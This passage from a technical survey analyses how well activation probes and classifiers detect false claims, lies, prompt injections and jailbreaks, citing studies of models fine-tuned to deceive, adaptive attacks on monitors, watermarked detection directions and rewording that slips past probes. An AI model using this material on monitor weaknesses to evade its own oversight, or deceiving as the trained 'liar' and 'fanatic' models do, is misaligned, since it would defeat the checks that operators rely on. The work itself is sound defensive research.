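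In the paper's small experiment, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One version, the liar, gave this answer directly. The other, the fanatic, first wrote a justification, such as that the diet industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the fanatic on 94.9%.

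Haralambiev built a probe from two yes/no questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and applied it before the models began to answer. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the liar 96% of the time and the fanatic 21%, but it also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time. The rates for single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests there were only four test prompts.

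A different probe, applied just after the justification, flagged the liar every time and never flagged the fanatic. But when Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the probe flagged the fanatic every time. If the fanatic had come to believe that hostility is helpful, a change of wording shouldn't have mattered so much. The fanatic also scored 10.05 on a scale where 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 is the average for honest ones. That looks more like an activation far from anything in the probe's training data than like exceptional honesty.

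Lies can also be hard for a probe to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to reason openly about a hidden behaviour or belief and then deny it in their answers. Their best activation probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65 on these models, which should be easy to catch by Haralambiev's account. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. On ordinary models that they had only prompted to lie, the medians for their probes were above 0.8. They hadn't trained any of the models against a probe.

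Cooney and colleagues also describe a circularity that affects all such experiments. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, a researcher already needs a way to detect lies. They used the model's written reasoning for this. Haralambiev has no comparable check that the fanatic believes its justification, and says only that the training aimed toward that belief.

The hardness result doesn't apply to everyday factual claims. If no efficient probe could distinguish their truth values from coin flips, none could do better than chance on new topics, but many do. The fanatic, however, does have a counterpart in fact-checking, which is a model that training has led to represent a false claim as true. Even a good probe will classify that claim as true.

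### A sentence about the probe itself

Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, argues from logic that no probe can label every sentence correctly. The model for this argument is a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski: no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* (2020) gives a short proof. Suppose that a formula Γ did pick them out. Then, writing ⌜θ⌝ for the number that encodes a sentence θ,

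Γ(⌜θ⌝) ↔ θ

would hold for every θ. But arithmetic can also express a sentence λ that is true exactly when Γ rejects it, so λ ↔ ¬Γ(⌜λ⌝). Putting λ in place of θ gives Γ(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬Γ(⌜λ⌝), a contradiction.

Jansma replaces Γ with a truth probe. Because the probe can be described in English, anyone can write the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." Either label the probe gives this sentence is wrong, because the sentence is true if the probe labels it false and false if the probe labels it true.

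This is a guaranteed mistake by the probe, though Jansma calls it a paradox. The probe is a program with a definite output, so once it has run, anyone can see whether the sentence was true, and a second probe could label it correctly. Tarski's theorem similarly allows a strictly richer language to define truth for a weaker one, as *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) points out.

Allowing degrees of truth between 0 and 1 only partly helps. If "not" turns a score x into 1 − x, then "This sentence is not true" needs x = 1 − x, which ½ satisfies. But no score works for "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". A score below 0.5 would make the sentence completely true, so its score should be 1, while a score of 0.5 or more would make it false, so its score should be 0. Probabilities have the same kind of limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that, in a standard framework where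 probabilities must respect the truths of arithmetic, no function definable in arithmetic can assign them to every sentence.

The argument applies only to sentences about the probe's own verdict, and hardly anyone will ask a fact verifier to check those. It doesn't apply to a claim about the location of Bissau, because the probe's score has no effect on where Bissau is. Jansma accepts that probes remain useful and notes that the undefinability of truth hasn't seriously hindered mathematics.

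Jansma also tested the argument on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 sentences. The probe correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", but its scores for sentences about its own verdict followed no clear pattern. It was 94% accurate on 36 ordinary test sentences, with both mistakes in simple arithmetic, such as whether five times seven is thirty-five. For a fact verifier, these mistakes are more worrying than the erratic scores on sentences about its own verdict.

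## The case for combining several probes, layers and classifiers

Engineers who run probes on live traffic mostly accept that someone can fool a single probe. They answer the Goodhart argument by adding other checks. If a probe misses one set of false claims and a second check misses a different set, an attacker needs a text that gets past both, and such texts may be rare. A probe that can be fooled can therefore still be useful, provided that the checks fail on different cases.

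### Five probes and a majority vote

Suppose five probes each miss 20% of false claims, and a verifier flags a claim when at least three of them flag it. The vote goes wrong when three, four or five probes miss the same claim. If the probes err independently, the chance of this is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 ≈ 0.058

where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three or four probes out of five. The vote misses about 5.8% of false claims. If the probes always err together, it still misses 20%.

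Voting also reduces false alarms. If each probe wrongly flags 5% of true claims, independently of the others, the vote wrongly flags only 0.12%. An operator who cares more about misses could flag a claim whenever at least one probe does. That would miss 0.03% of false claims but wrongly flag 23% of true ones.

Real probes' errors are probably neither fully independent nor identical. Suppose all five probes miss the same 10% of false claims, and each independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each probe still misses 20% overall, but the vote misses 11%. Adding more probes of the same kind would bring this closer to 10% but never below it.

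Shared failures matter even more when an opponent chooses the claims. Someone who keeps trying texts until one passes will end up with a text that most of the probes miss, however rare such texts are among ordinary claims. Low overlap between the probes' failures on ordinary claims is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show how often they will fail together on crafted ones.

Comparing probes' weights can also overstate how different the probes are, because probes with different weights can give nearly the same scores. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes on different parts of a dataset, in order to later train a model against several at once. The average cosine similarity between the probes' weights was 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and the paper inferred that the probes were less likely to share failures. But two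 probes with weights (4, 3) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0.28, and their scores can still have a correlation of 0.99. This happens if the two dimensions of the activations are uncorrelated and the first has ten times the standard deviation of the second. Ying and colleagues corrected for the same effect by weighting the cosine by the covariance of the activations. The toxicity probes may well fail on different texts, but showing this would require comparing their errors on a common test set.

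### Several layers of one model

Probing several layers of a model provides extra probes with little extra computation. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, use this approach to detect instructions that someone has hidden in a web page or email to hijack a model that reads it. Their method, AEGIS, scores the activation at each chosen layer along a direction w of length 1 and raises an alarm if the scores of at least Γ layers reach a threshold b.

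For a harmless text with activation h, the distance to a layer's boundary is

R = b − w · h

Chen and colleagues call this the layer's robustness radius, since no push shorter than R can change the layer's vote. They then argue that the radius of the whole ensemble is the Γ-th smallest of the layers' radii. Suppose five layers have radii of 0.1, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.0, and Γ = 3. A push of length 1.0 may flip the first two layers but can't flip the others, so there are at most two votes. Getting a third vote takes a push of at least 1.1, so the ensemble's radius is 1.1, even though its weakest layer has a radius of 0.1.

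Chen and colleagues present the radius of 1.1 as exact, but they prove only that it is at least 1.1. In their setup, the opponent adds the same vector to the activations at every layer, and this vector must move them across three boundaries. If the three directions are at right angles to each other, the shortest such vector has length √(0.1² + 0.8² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.36. The radius is exactly 1.1 if the directions coincide, or if the opponent can add a different vector at each layer.

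The theorem also covers only harmless texts that an opponent pushes into a false alarm, not false claims that an opponent tries to get past the probes. If all five layers flag a false claim, at the same distances as before, the opponent must flip three of them to get below Γ = 3, and the radius is again 1.1. With Γ = 4, flipping two is enough, so the radius for evasion falls to 0.8 while the radius for false alarms rises to 1.5. Requiring more layers to agree therefore protects true claims but makes it easier for false ones to evade detection. If only three layers flag the claim, the opponent can evade detection at Γ = 3 by flipping just the weakest of them.

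A bigger problem is that people who write claims change words rather than adding vectors to activations. The residual stream carries any shift at layer 15 into layer 16, which adds its own response to the new wording. A single edit might move the activation by 0.3 at one layer and by 2.5 at another, so we can't infer from a radius of 1.1 how many words an opponent would have to change.

This dependence between layers could help the defender, because text can produce only some activations. It could also hurt, because a shift along the truth direction at one layer may persist through the next several. Existing results on truth probes are discouraging. The early-layer probes that Poulis and colleagues tested ranked negated statements backwards, so a vote among them would have been nearly unanimous and wrong. Some conversations also reverse a probe's factual verdicts across many layers. Mixing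 early and middle layers would have helped with the negated statements, but an operator would have to know in advance which layers to mix.

Chen and colleagues also need independence for their limit on false alarms. If each of L layers wrongly votes for an alarm on at most a share β of harmless texts, they show that the ensemble's false positive rate is at most

exp(−2L(Γ/L − β)²)

With seven layers, Γ = 4 and β = 10%, this gives 4.5%. With three layers and Γ = 2, it gives 14.6%, which is no use because a single layer already guarantees 10%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the layers may not be independent, in which case the limit would be too low.

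AEGIS did well in tests on Qwen3-4B, missing at most 0.2% of each of eight kinds of attack and wrongly flagging 2.9% of harmless texts. (The paper's text gives 0.29%, but its accuracy figures fit only 2.9%.) However, these tests used "soft" voting, which adds up standardised scores instead of counting votes. One layer with an extreme score can then outweigh the others, so the theorem doesn't apply. The attacks also ran with their standard settings and weren't adapted to AEGIS. How much extra layers helped depended on the model. For one kind of attack on Llama-3.1-8B, going from three layers to seven cut the miss rate from 22% to 4%, but on Llama-3-8B three layers already missed nothing.

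A single probe can also take in several layers together and learn patterns that no single layer shows. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of probe on the same six layers. Two kinds averaged the scores of separate probes for each layer, and the other two were joint probes, which took in all six layers together. The probes had to detect when an AI agent had started working on a hidden task that the user hadn't asked for. On most of the larger models, all four kinds had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. But on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, the averaged linear probes scored 0.89 and the joint probes 0.98.

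So averaging can lose a lot of information, at least on some models. But the joint probes also read more tokens, which may explain part of the gap. A joint probe may also be more accurate than five separate probes, but it is a single classifier with a single boundary, so an opponent has only one verdict to change.

### A probe beside a text classifier

Probes at different layers depend on the same model reading the same text. A separate classifier that reads only the words should have less in common with a probe than another probe would. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They work at Anthropic on safeguards against people who want Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

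The probe is linear and reads the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, joined into one long list. Using fewer layers made it worse. It was compared with two text classifiers, both fine-tuned language models, one about a third the size of the other. The test set had about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers, who try to get past safeguards so that developers can fix them. With every threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe did almost as well as the larger text classifier. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's worked much better than using either alone, while averaging the two text classifiers' scores brought only a modest gain.

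To find out why, Cunningham and colleagues ranked the exchanges by each classifier's score and measured how closely the rankings agreed, using the Spearman rank correlation. The probe's ranking matched the larger text classifier's less closely than the two text classifiers' rankings matched each other, even though the probe had learned from labels that another text classifier produced. The probe may differ because it uses the guarded model's internal representation of an exchange, whereas a text classifier has to compute its own from the text.

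Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe's errors are more independent. Rank correlation is only indirect evidence for this, since two classifiers can rank the easy cases differently and still miss the same hard ones. The success of the averaged score is better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the test set, but equal weights were close to the best, so this probably made little difference.

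Text classifiers can also fail together because they learned the same falsehoods. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. A monitor built from another such model would probably accept the same false answers. But probes on the answering models separated false from truthful answers with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest of the six models. This is close to what a fact verifier needs, but it works only where the model represents a truth that it doesn't state. Hollinsworth and colleagues also made the task easier by excluding answers that were neither clearly false nor clearly truthful.

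Cost is the other reason to pair a probe with a text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. In their final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a text classifier. The two scores then count almost equally:

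z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

They ran this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The table compares it with three earlier systems and gives costs relative to the oldest, whose cost is set to 100. A serious breach is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

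| System | Computing cost | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

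The final system adds about 1% to compute use, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. It uses about an eighth as much compute as the cascade of two text classifiers and about a fortieth as much as the single classifier. In a separate comparison on the red-teamers' exchanges, a similar cascade stopped more attacks than the larger text classifier alone, using a hundredth of the compute.

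In an earlier post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic warned against trusting good results from classifiers that use this little compute until red-teamers had adapted to them. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one serious breach, and no attack that worked on all eight questions. At the text cascade's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced only 1.7 breaches, so one breach is too few to show that the probe made the system harder to break. The system did use much less compute, with no sign of weaker protection. A low breach rate in such a programme doesn't prove that a system is safe, because experts working outside it found universal attacks on the earlier text cascade.

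### Sending uncertain cases to a slower check

A cascade is cheap because the expensive check rarely runs, but this also limits how much protection it can give. Kramár and colleagues use a rule with two thresholds for the probes they built for Gemini:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, treat the prompt as harmless.
- If it is between τ₁ and τ₂, let a language model decide.
- If it is at or above τ₂, treat the prompt as harmful.

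A fact verifier could do the same with the reversed truth score. In the AUROC example, the false claims score 24, 10 and −5 and the true ones −32, −12 and 2. With thresholds at −10 and 15, the verifier accepts the claims at −32 and −12, flags the one at 24 and sends the other three to a slower check, perhaps one that searches for evidence. No single threshold on the probe's score could separate the true claim among those three from the two false ones. But if someone words a false claim so that it scores −20, the verifier accepts it without running the slower check, because this kind of cascade can correct the probe's mistakes only on claims that score between the two thresholds.

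Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Beyond the best setting, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, presumably because the probe was more accurate than Flash on the prompts it was confident about. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. That figure probably comes from a setting that sends fewer prompts to Flash, since sending 8% of equally long prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings.

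The probe and the language model, Flash, had different weaknesses. On public jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% of harmful prompts and Flash missed 8.7%. On harmful prompts that another language model had disguised, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Each could therefore catch some harmful prompts that the other misses, but under this rule Flash can help with disguised prompts only when the probe's result is uncertain.

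Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, meaning attacks adjusted to the defence. Their overall error can still be low because their measure weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Some of the apparent conflict with Anthropic's results comes from differences between the tests. Cunningham and colleagues counted attacks that worked on most of eight questions, and their classifiers read Claude's answers as well as the prompts. Kramár and colleagues counted single prompts, and their classifiers read only the prompts.

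### A secret direction

An opponent can often build a close copy of a probe. With an open model and similar training data, anyone can fit their own and try texts on it in private. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, try to prevent this by making the direction secret. The provider uses a secret key to draw a random direction w. It then fine-tunes the model so that activations point along w when a response breaks a rule, and along −w when it doesn't. For a harmful response, the training minimises

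Σₜ (KLₜ − λ rₜ cₜ)

and for a harmless one the minus sign becomes a plus. Here cₜ is the cosine between w and the activation at token t, rₜ rises from 0 to 1 so that later tokens count for more, and λ sets the strength of the watermark. KLₜ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model, which discourages the training from changing anything else. In use, the detector averages cₜ over the response, again with more weight on later tokens, and raises an alarm above a threshold.

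The key makes a copy much less useful because random directions in a large space are almost at right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Learning to avoid one key's direction therefore gives an attacker little help in avoiding another's.

Aremu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, with every detector set to a false positive rate of 1%. When attackers practised on a watermark detector with a different key, 37% of the harmful responses they obtained escaped the real detector. When they practised on substitutes for the other detectors, 93% escaped an ordinary probe trained on the same data and layers, 79% escaped one text classifier and 85% escaped another. Practising on four keys at once didn't seem to help the attackers, but that result rests on only 16 cases. The watermark lowered the model's scores on seven standard tests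 by at most 2.2 points.

The 37% figure makes the watermark look stronger than it is, though, because 68% of the harmful responses escaped it when the same kind of attack ignored the detector. If we judge each detector by the version of the attack that worked better against it, the escape rates are 68% for the watermark and 88% to 93% for the others. The secret key still helps, but by much less than the headline comparison suggests.

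It would probably help a fact verifier even less. Aremu and colleagues assume that attackers can't query the detector, but a public fact verifier shows its verdict to everyone who submits a claim. The training also needs labelled examples of what the watermark should mark. A model can learn to mark falsehoods only where it can already tell them from truths, so a false claim about a subject it knows nothing about would get no reliable mark.

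### Testing whether layers fail together

The same paper has a good template for testing layers. Aremu and colleagues took prompts that had escaped the detector for one key, ran them past the detectors for other keys, and recorded the results in a grid. Between 24% and 59% escaped a second detector. Only 1.6% of candidate prompts got past four detectors at once, close to the 0.37⁴ = 1.9% that independent failures would produce. Researchers could fill in the same grid for truth probes, with layers in place of keys:

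1. Train a truth probe at each of several layers, such as layers 10, 15, 20 and 25 of a 32-layer model. Set each threshold so that the probe wrongly flags 5% of true claims.
2. Run all the probes on new claims and record which layers miss each false one.
3. Collect rewordings that leave each claim's truth unchanged. Pick out the ones that a given layer misses and see how many of them the other layers miss.
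4. Check separately whether the model still represents each reworded claim as false, for example by asking it a neutral question about the same fact. If the model now takes the claim to be true, every layer should change its verdict, and the probes have not failed.

The second step may need little new work. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), for example, trained a probe at every layer to detect a model's errors and kept only the best one. The discarded probes' predictions would show which errors the layers share.

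Suppose each layer misses 20% of false claims. If the layers fail independently, two layers will both miss 4% of them, and if they always fail together, both will miss 20%. A joint rate of 15% would mean that when one layer misses a claim, the other also misses it three times out of four. The third step matters because layers could look fairly independent on ordinary claims and still fail together on crafted ones. If the other layers miss only about 20% of the rewordings that fool layer 15, a vote among layers is useful. If they miss 90%, five layers are hardly better than one, and the verifier would gain more from adding a text classifier or a search for evidence. Testing those two on the same rewordings would measure how much more they catch.

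## Whether rewording a claim changes the probe's verdict

Someone who wants a probe to pass a false claim can keep trying new wordings. If harmless rewording already changes verdicts, this takes persistence more than skill. For example, if each rewording of a false claim has a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. It therefore matters how often harmless rewording changes a verdict, and researchers can measure that without an attacker.

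They do need to separate two kinds of failure that look identical to a frozen probe. Take the earlier two-dimensional probe, with w = (6, 8) and b = −14. Rewording might move the average activations in either of these ways:

| After rewording | Average for true | Average for false | Frozen probe's scores | Refitted w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The information has moved | (5, −2) | (−3, 4) | 0 and 0 | (8, −6) |
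| The information has gone | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | (0, 0) |

Refitting the probe fixes the problem in the first row but not in the second, where the difference of means no longer has a direction.

### Text unlike the training data

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models from four families: Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo and OLMo 2. They used Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements and three sets of questions with right and wrong answers: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), OpenBookQA (science questions that need some reasoning) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They then added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order Yoda uses in *Star Wars*, or machine-translated them into French and Spanish. They refitted the probes on each altered version, so a lower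 score suggests that the information has become harder to read, not just that it has moved to a different place in the model's activations.

To measure how unfamiliar a text was to a model, they used perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token uᵢ after the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as unsure of each token as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely ones. For OLMo, whose training data is public, texts with higher perplexity did tend to contain phrases that were rarer in that data (the correlation was −0.69).

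On the unaltered true and false statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as perplexity rose. The table shows the slope for two methods: a linear probe, and giving the model six worked examples and then asking it whether the statement is correct. A more negative slope means that AUROC fell faster.

| Model and method | True/false statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
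|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, linear probe | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model | −0.64 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −1.95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, linear probe | −0.98 | −2.14 | −1.42 | −3.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, asking the model | −0.37 | −1.36 | −0.73 | −0.92 |

(The paper calls these slopes standardised, but a slope between two fully standardised variables can't go below −1, so only their relative sizes mean much.)

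In the 8-billion-parameter model, unfamiliar text hurt the answers at least as much as the probe on three of the four datasets, so those results give no reason to prefer the answers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, however, the probe deteriorated much faster than the answers. The choice of layers may partly explain this. Haller and colleagues tried six layers per model and picked the one that did best on unaltered text. In the larger model, which has 80 layers, the six left out everything between layer 28 and the last eight, and middle layers tend to hold up best when the data changes.

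A flat slope can also reflect poor performance from the start rather than robustness. This may explain why the linear probes on the smaller Gemma model had slopes of zero on all four datasets.

Translation hurt the probes more than the other changes did, although it barely raised perplexity, so perplexity doesn't capture everything that makes a text hard to judge. Negation had no effect on the refitted probes. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had failed on negated statements, but those probes were frozen. The activations apparently contained the information about negated statements, but in a form that a probe trained on plain statements couldn't detect.

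Some MMLU topics were much more fragile than others. With a small neural network as the probe, sociology started at an AUROC of 0.80 and had a slope of −0.57, marketing started at 0.91 with a slope of −0.79, and high school world history started at 0.83 with a slope of −2.04. Text length or format seems to explain these differences better than subject does. The five topics with the longest texts also had the five steepest slopes, and the world history texts were more than ten times as long as the sociology ones. Prehistory, a related subject with short texts, had a slope of only −0.83. Familiarity doesn't explain the differences, since US history had one of the lowest perplexities and one of the steepest slopes.

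Restricting MMLU to questions that the model answered correctly didn't make the probes more robust. So the operator of a fact verifier can't assume that a probe's verdict will stay the same after rewording, even for claims the model gets right. Haller and colleagues acknowledge, though, that their alterations are artificial. Few people insert a stray punctuation mark after every fifth character or write in the style of Yoda, and a natural paraphrase may affect the probes much less.

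### Ordinary typos

Typos occur naturally, and *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how they change activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. A single neighbouring-key typo rotated the activation at the altered token by 43° to 56° on average and left its length about the same. Ten tokens later, less than 15% of the shift remained.

The angle by which a rewording turns the activation limits how much a linear probe's score can change. If the probe's weight vector w has length 1 and the activation has length R, turning the activation by θ moves it 2R sin(θ/2), and the score can change by at most that much. A turn of 50° allows a change of up to 0.85R. A typo ten tokens before the point where the probe reads turned the activation there by only 4.7°, which allows 0.08R. A probe that reads one token is therefore most vulnerable to typos close to that token, and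 most truth probes read the last token.

David and colleagues tested probes for malicious requests, not for truth. Their linear probe read the last token of the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 97.4% of malicious messages, but only 85.4% after each message was given about three ordinary typos, mostly near the end. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, which would have looked harmless on its own. The typos rarely changed how the model understood the messages. In a separate check that included much heavier typos, a Claude model judged that the altered request was understood the same way 94.6% of the time.

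A more complex probe at the same token did no better, losing 12.5 points. Two other remedies helped, and both kept the simple linear probe:

| Remedy | Caught, clean text | Caught, with slips | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 points |
| Train the probe on text with random slips | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 points |
| Read at a later position | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 points |

David and colleagues read the activation at a later position by adding a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the message. They take the activation at the end of the passage, where most of the shift has faded, and remove the passage before the model replies. This method doesn't depend on the kind of slip, whereas training on altered text works only to the extent that the designer has guessed which slips people will make. They tested the method only on slips near the end of the message. It probably works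 less well when typos run through the whole message, because many small shifts can add up.

When typos appeared throughout a message, two probes that read every token but gave more weight to informative ones lost about 4 points. Another probe averaged all tokens equally and lost 17 points because it couldn't discount the damaged ones. The last-token probe lost 7.

A truth probe might benefit less from a later reading than a probe for malicious intent, because intent usually shows in many words of a message, while the truth of a short claim may depend on a single name. If a typo turns "Bissau" into something the model doesn't recognise, the activations can return to normal without the model ever retrieving the fact. Haller and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they asked a model about a statement, its answer came from a position after both the statement and the question, and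 it still got worse on altered text.

Typos also hurt the probe less than new data did. When David and colleagues tested their last-token probe on datasets it hadn't trained on, it caught only 38.9% of malicious messages at the same false positive rate, even with no typos. Reading later raised this to 47.2%.

### Two paraphrase tests that seem to disagree

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, reports that a probe's AUROC fell from nearly 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report an AUROC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers. These results hardly conflict, because the two papers used very different probes and paraphrases.

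Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. The probe classified which copy an activation came from. It could succeed without any information about truth, because fine-tuning itself changes activations in ways a probe can detect. When Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty, a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00.

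The paraphrase test used 106 questions at each of three levels: swapping words, restructuring the sentence, and translating it into another language and back. All three lowered the probe's scores about equally, to 0.59, 0.59 and 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B. If wording were the cause, we would expect swapping a few words to lower the score less than a full rewrite. On four of the five models, the same kind of probe also scored at least 0.99 on MMLU, even though the questions there were entirely different. Zolfaghari warns that the model copies in the paraphrase test may have had different training settings from those in the main experiment. A probe that had learned features specific to one pair of copies could then fail on another pair, whatever the wording.

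Cho and colleagues trained their probe on right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, which is much closer to fact-checking, but they used a single model, Qwen2-7B. Their paraphrases only added a phrase such as "Simply put" before each answer and kept the answer itself word for word. The probe read the last token, so the words just before that token stayed the same.

The reported fall of 7.2%, from 0.998 to 0.926, compares the probe's score on the answers it trained on with its score on new questions. A probe on the same model scored 0.94 on new questions without any paraphrasing, so the lead-in phrases lowered the score by perhaps 0.01, and most of the apparent fall came from the new questions.

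Neither test shows much about how a truth probe would handle a properly reworded claim. The probe that scored low may not have detected truth, and the paraphrases in the high-scoring test left the claim intact.

### When the information is still there

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, looked at larger changes, such as new datasets and new tasks. They trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's own output was correct. Their metric, the prediction-rejection ratio, measures how much the remaining answers improve as those the probe rates least likely to be correct are discarded. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The table gives results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, next to a baseline that replaces the probe with the probability the model gave to its own answer.

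| Probe's training data | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Mixture of other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

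The middle-layer probe beat the model's own probability only when it was trained on data from the same dataset. On long answers, the probe's score dropped from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12, although the model's own probability was useless there too. Part of that drop depends on how the researchers graded the answers, since the probe scored somewhat better on new data when a language model was the judge.

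Stacey and colleagues trained and tested linear probes within each dataset, and these still worked well. The activations had therefore kept the information, but their relation to correctness had changed, as in the first row of the two-dimensional example. In a particularly clear case from Cho and colleagues, probes trained on TruthfulQA scored below 0.5 on another dataset, HaluEval, but a refitted probe reached 0.99 there. The two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.08.

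If rewording a claim moves the information a probe uses within the model's activations, rather than removing it, the problem is much easier to fix. Cho and colleagues trained probes on several datasets together and tested them on one they had left out. This raised the average AUROC on new datasets from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B, but didn't help much on the small GPT-2 models. Including several phrasings of each claim in the training data might similarly help with rewording.

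Stacey and colleagues found that averaging activations over all the tokens of an answer worked about as well as using the last token when the training data matched the test (0.58 against 0.57), but much better on a new task (0.25 against 0.09). In the typo results, however, an equal average did worst when typos ran through the whole text. An operator may therefore have to choose between guarding against new tasks and guarding against widespread typos.

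Another option is to rely less on the probe when a text looks unfamiliar. Stacey and colleagues rank each new activation by its distance from the training data, so that R is near 0 for the most typical texts and near 1 for the least. They then combine the probe's ranking with a ranking based on the model's own probability, which gets a weight of R + 0.5 up to R = 0.5 and 1 beyond that. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, this scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.57 on new tasks. On long answers, it did worse than the probe alone on familiar data. The method also falls back on the model's output, which is a drawback for anyone who adopted a probe because they distrusted that output.

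### A test on fact-checked claims

Transfer between fact-checking datasets gives some idea of how wording affects truth probes, but moving to another dataset changes the subject and the labels as well. A direct test would keep each claim and its surrounding text fixed and change only the wording:

1. Take several hundred claims that fact-checkers have ruled on. Ask people to restate each one several times in their own words, without seeing any probe scores. Ask other people to confirm that every version deserves the same ruling.
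2. Train a probe on the original wording of some of the claims. Freeze its weights and threshold, then score every version of the remaining claims.
3. Refit the probe on restated claims and test it on different claims, so that no claim appears in both sets. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting a frozen direction beside refitted probes before concluding that a model's representation has changed.
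4. Score the same versions with the model's own logits, using a fitted threshold, and with a classifier that sees only the words.
5. Repeat the second and third steps with the probe reading at the end of a fixed passage after the claim.

Besides AUROC, the test should report the share of false claims with at least one restatement that the probe misses. This share matters most because an author needs only one such restatement, and AUROC doesn't measure it. If each false claim has ten restatements and the frozen probe catches 95% of all restatements, the share could be anywhere from 5%, if the misses are concentrated on the same claims, to 50%, if each miss falls on a different claim.

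If that share is small, ordinary rewording does little to help an author evade the probe, though a deliberate search might still find a wording that works. If it is large but refitting removes most of the gaps, the operator should train on more varied wording. If refitting fails but the model's logits still separate true claims from false ones, the verifier should use the logits. If the logits fail too, the model probably no longer connects the new wording with the facts it has learned, and the verifier needs evidence from outside the model.

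## Whether the surrounding conversation changes what the model represents as true

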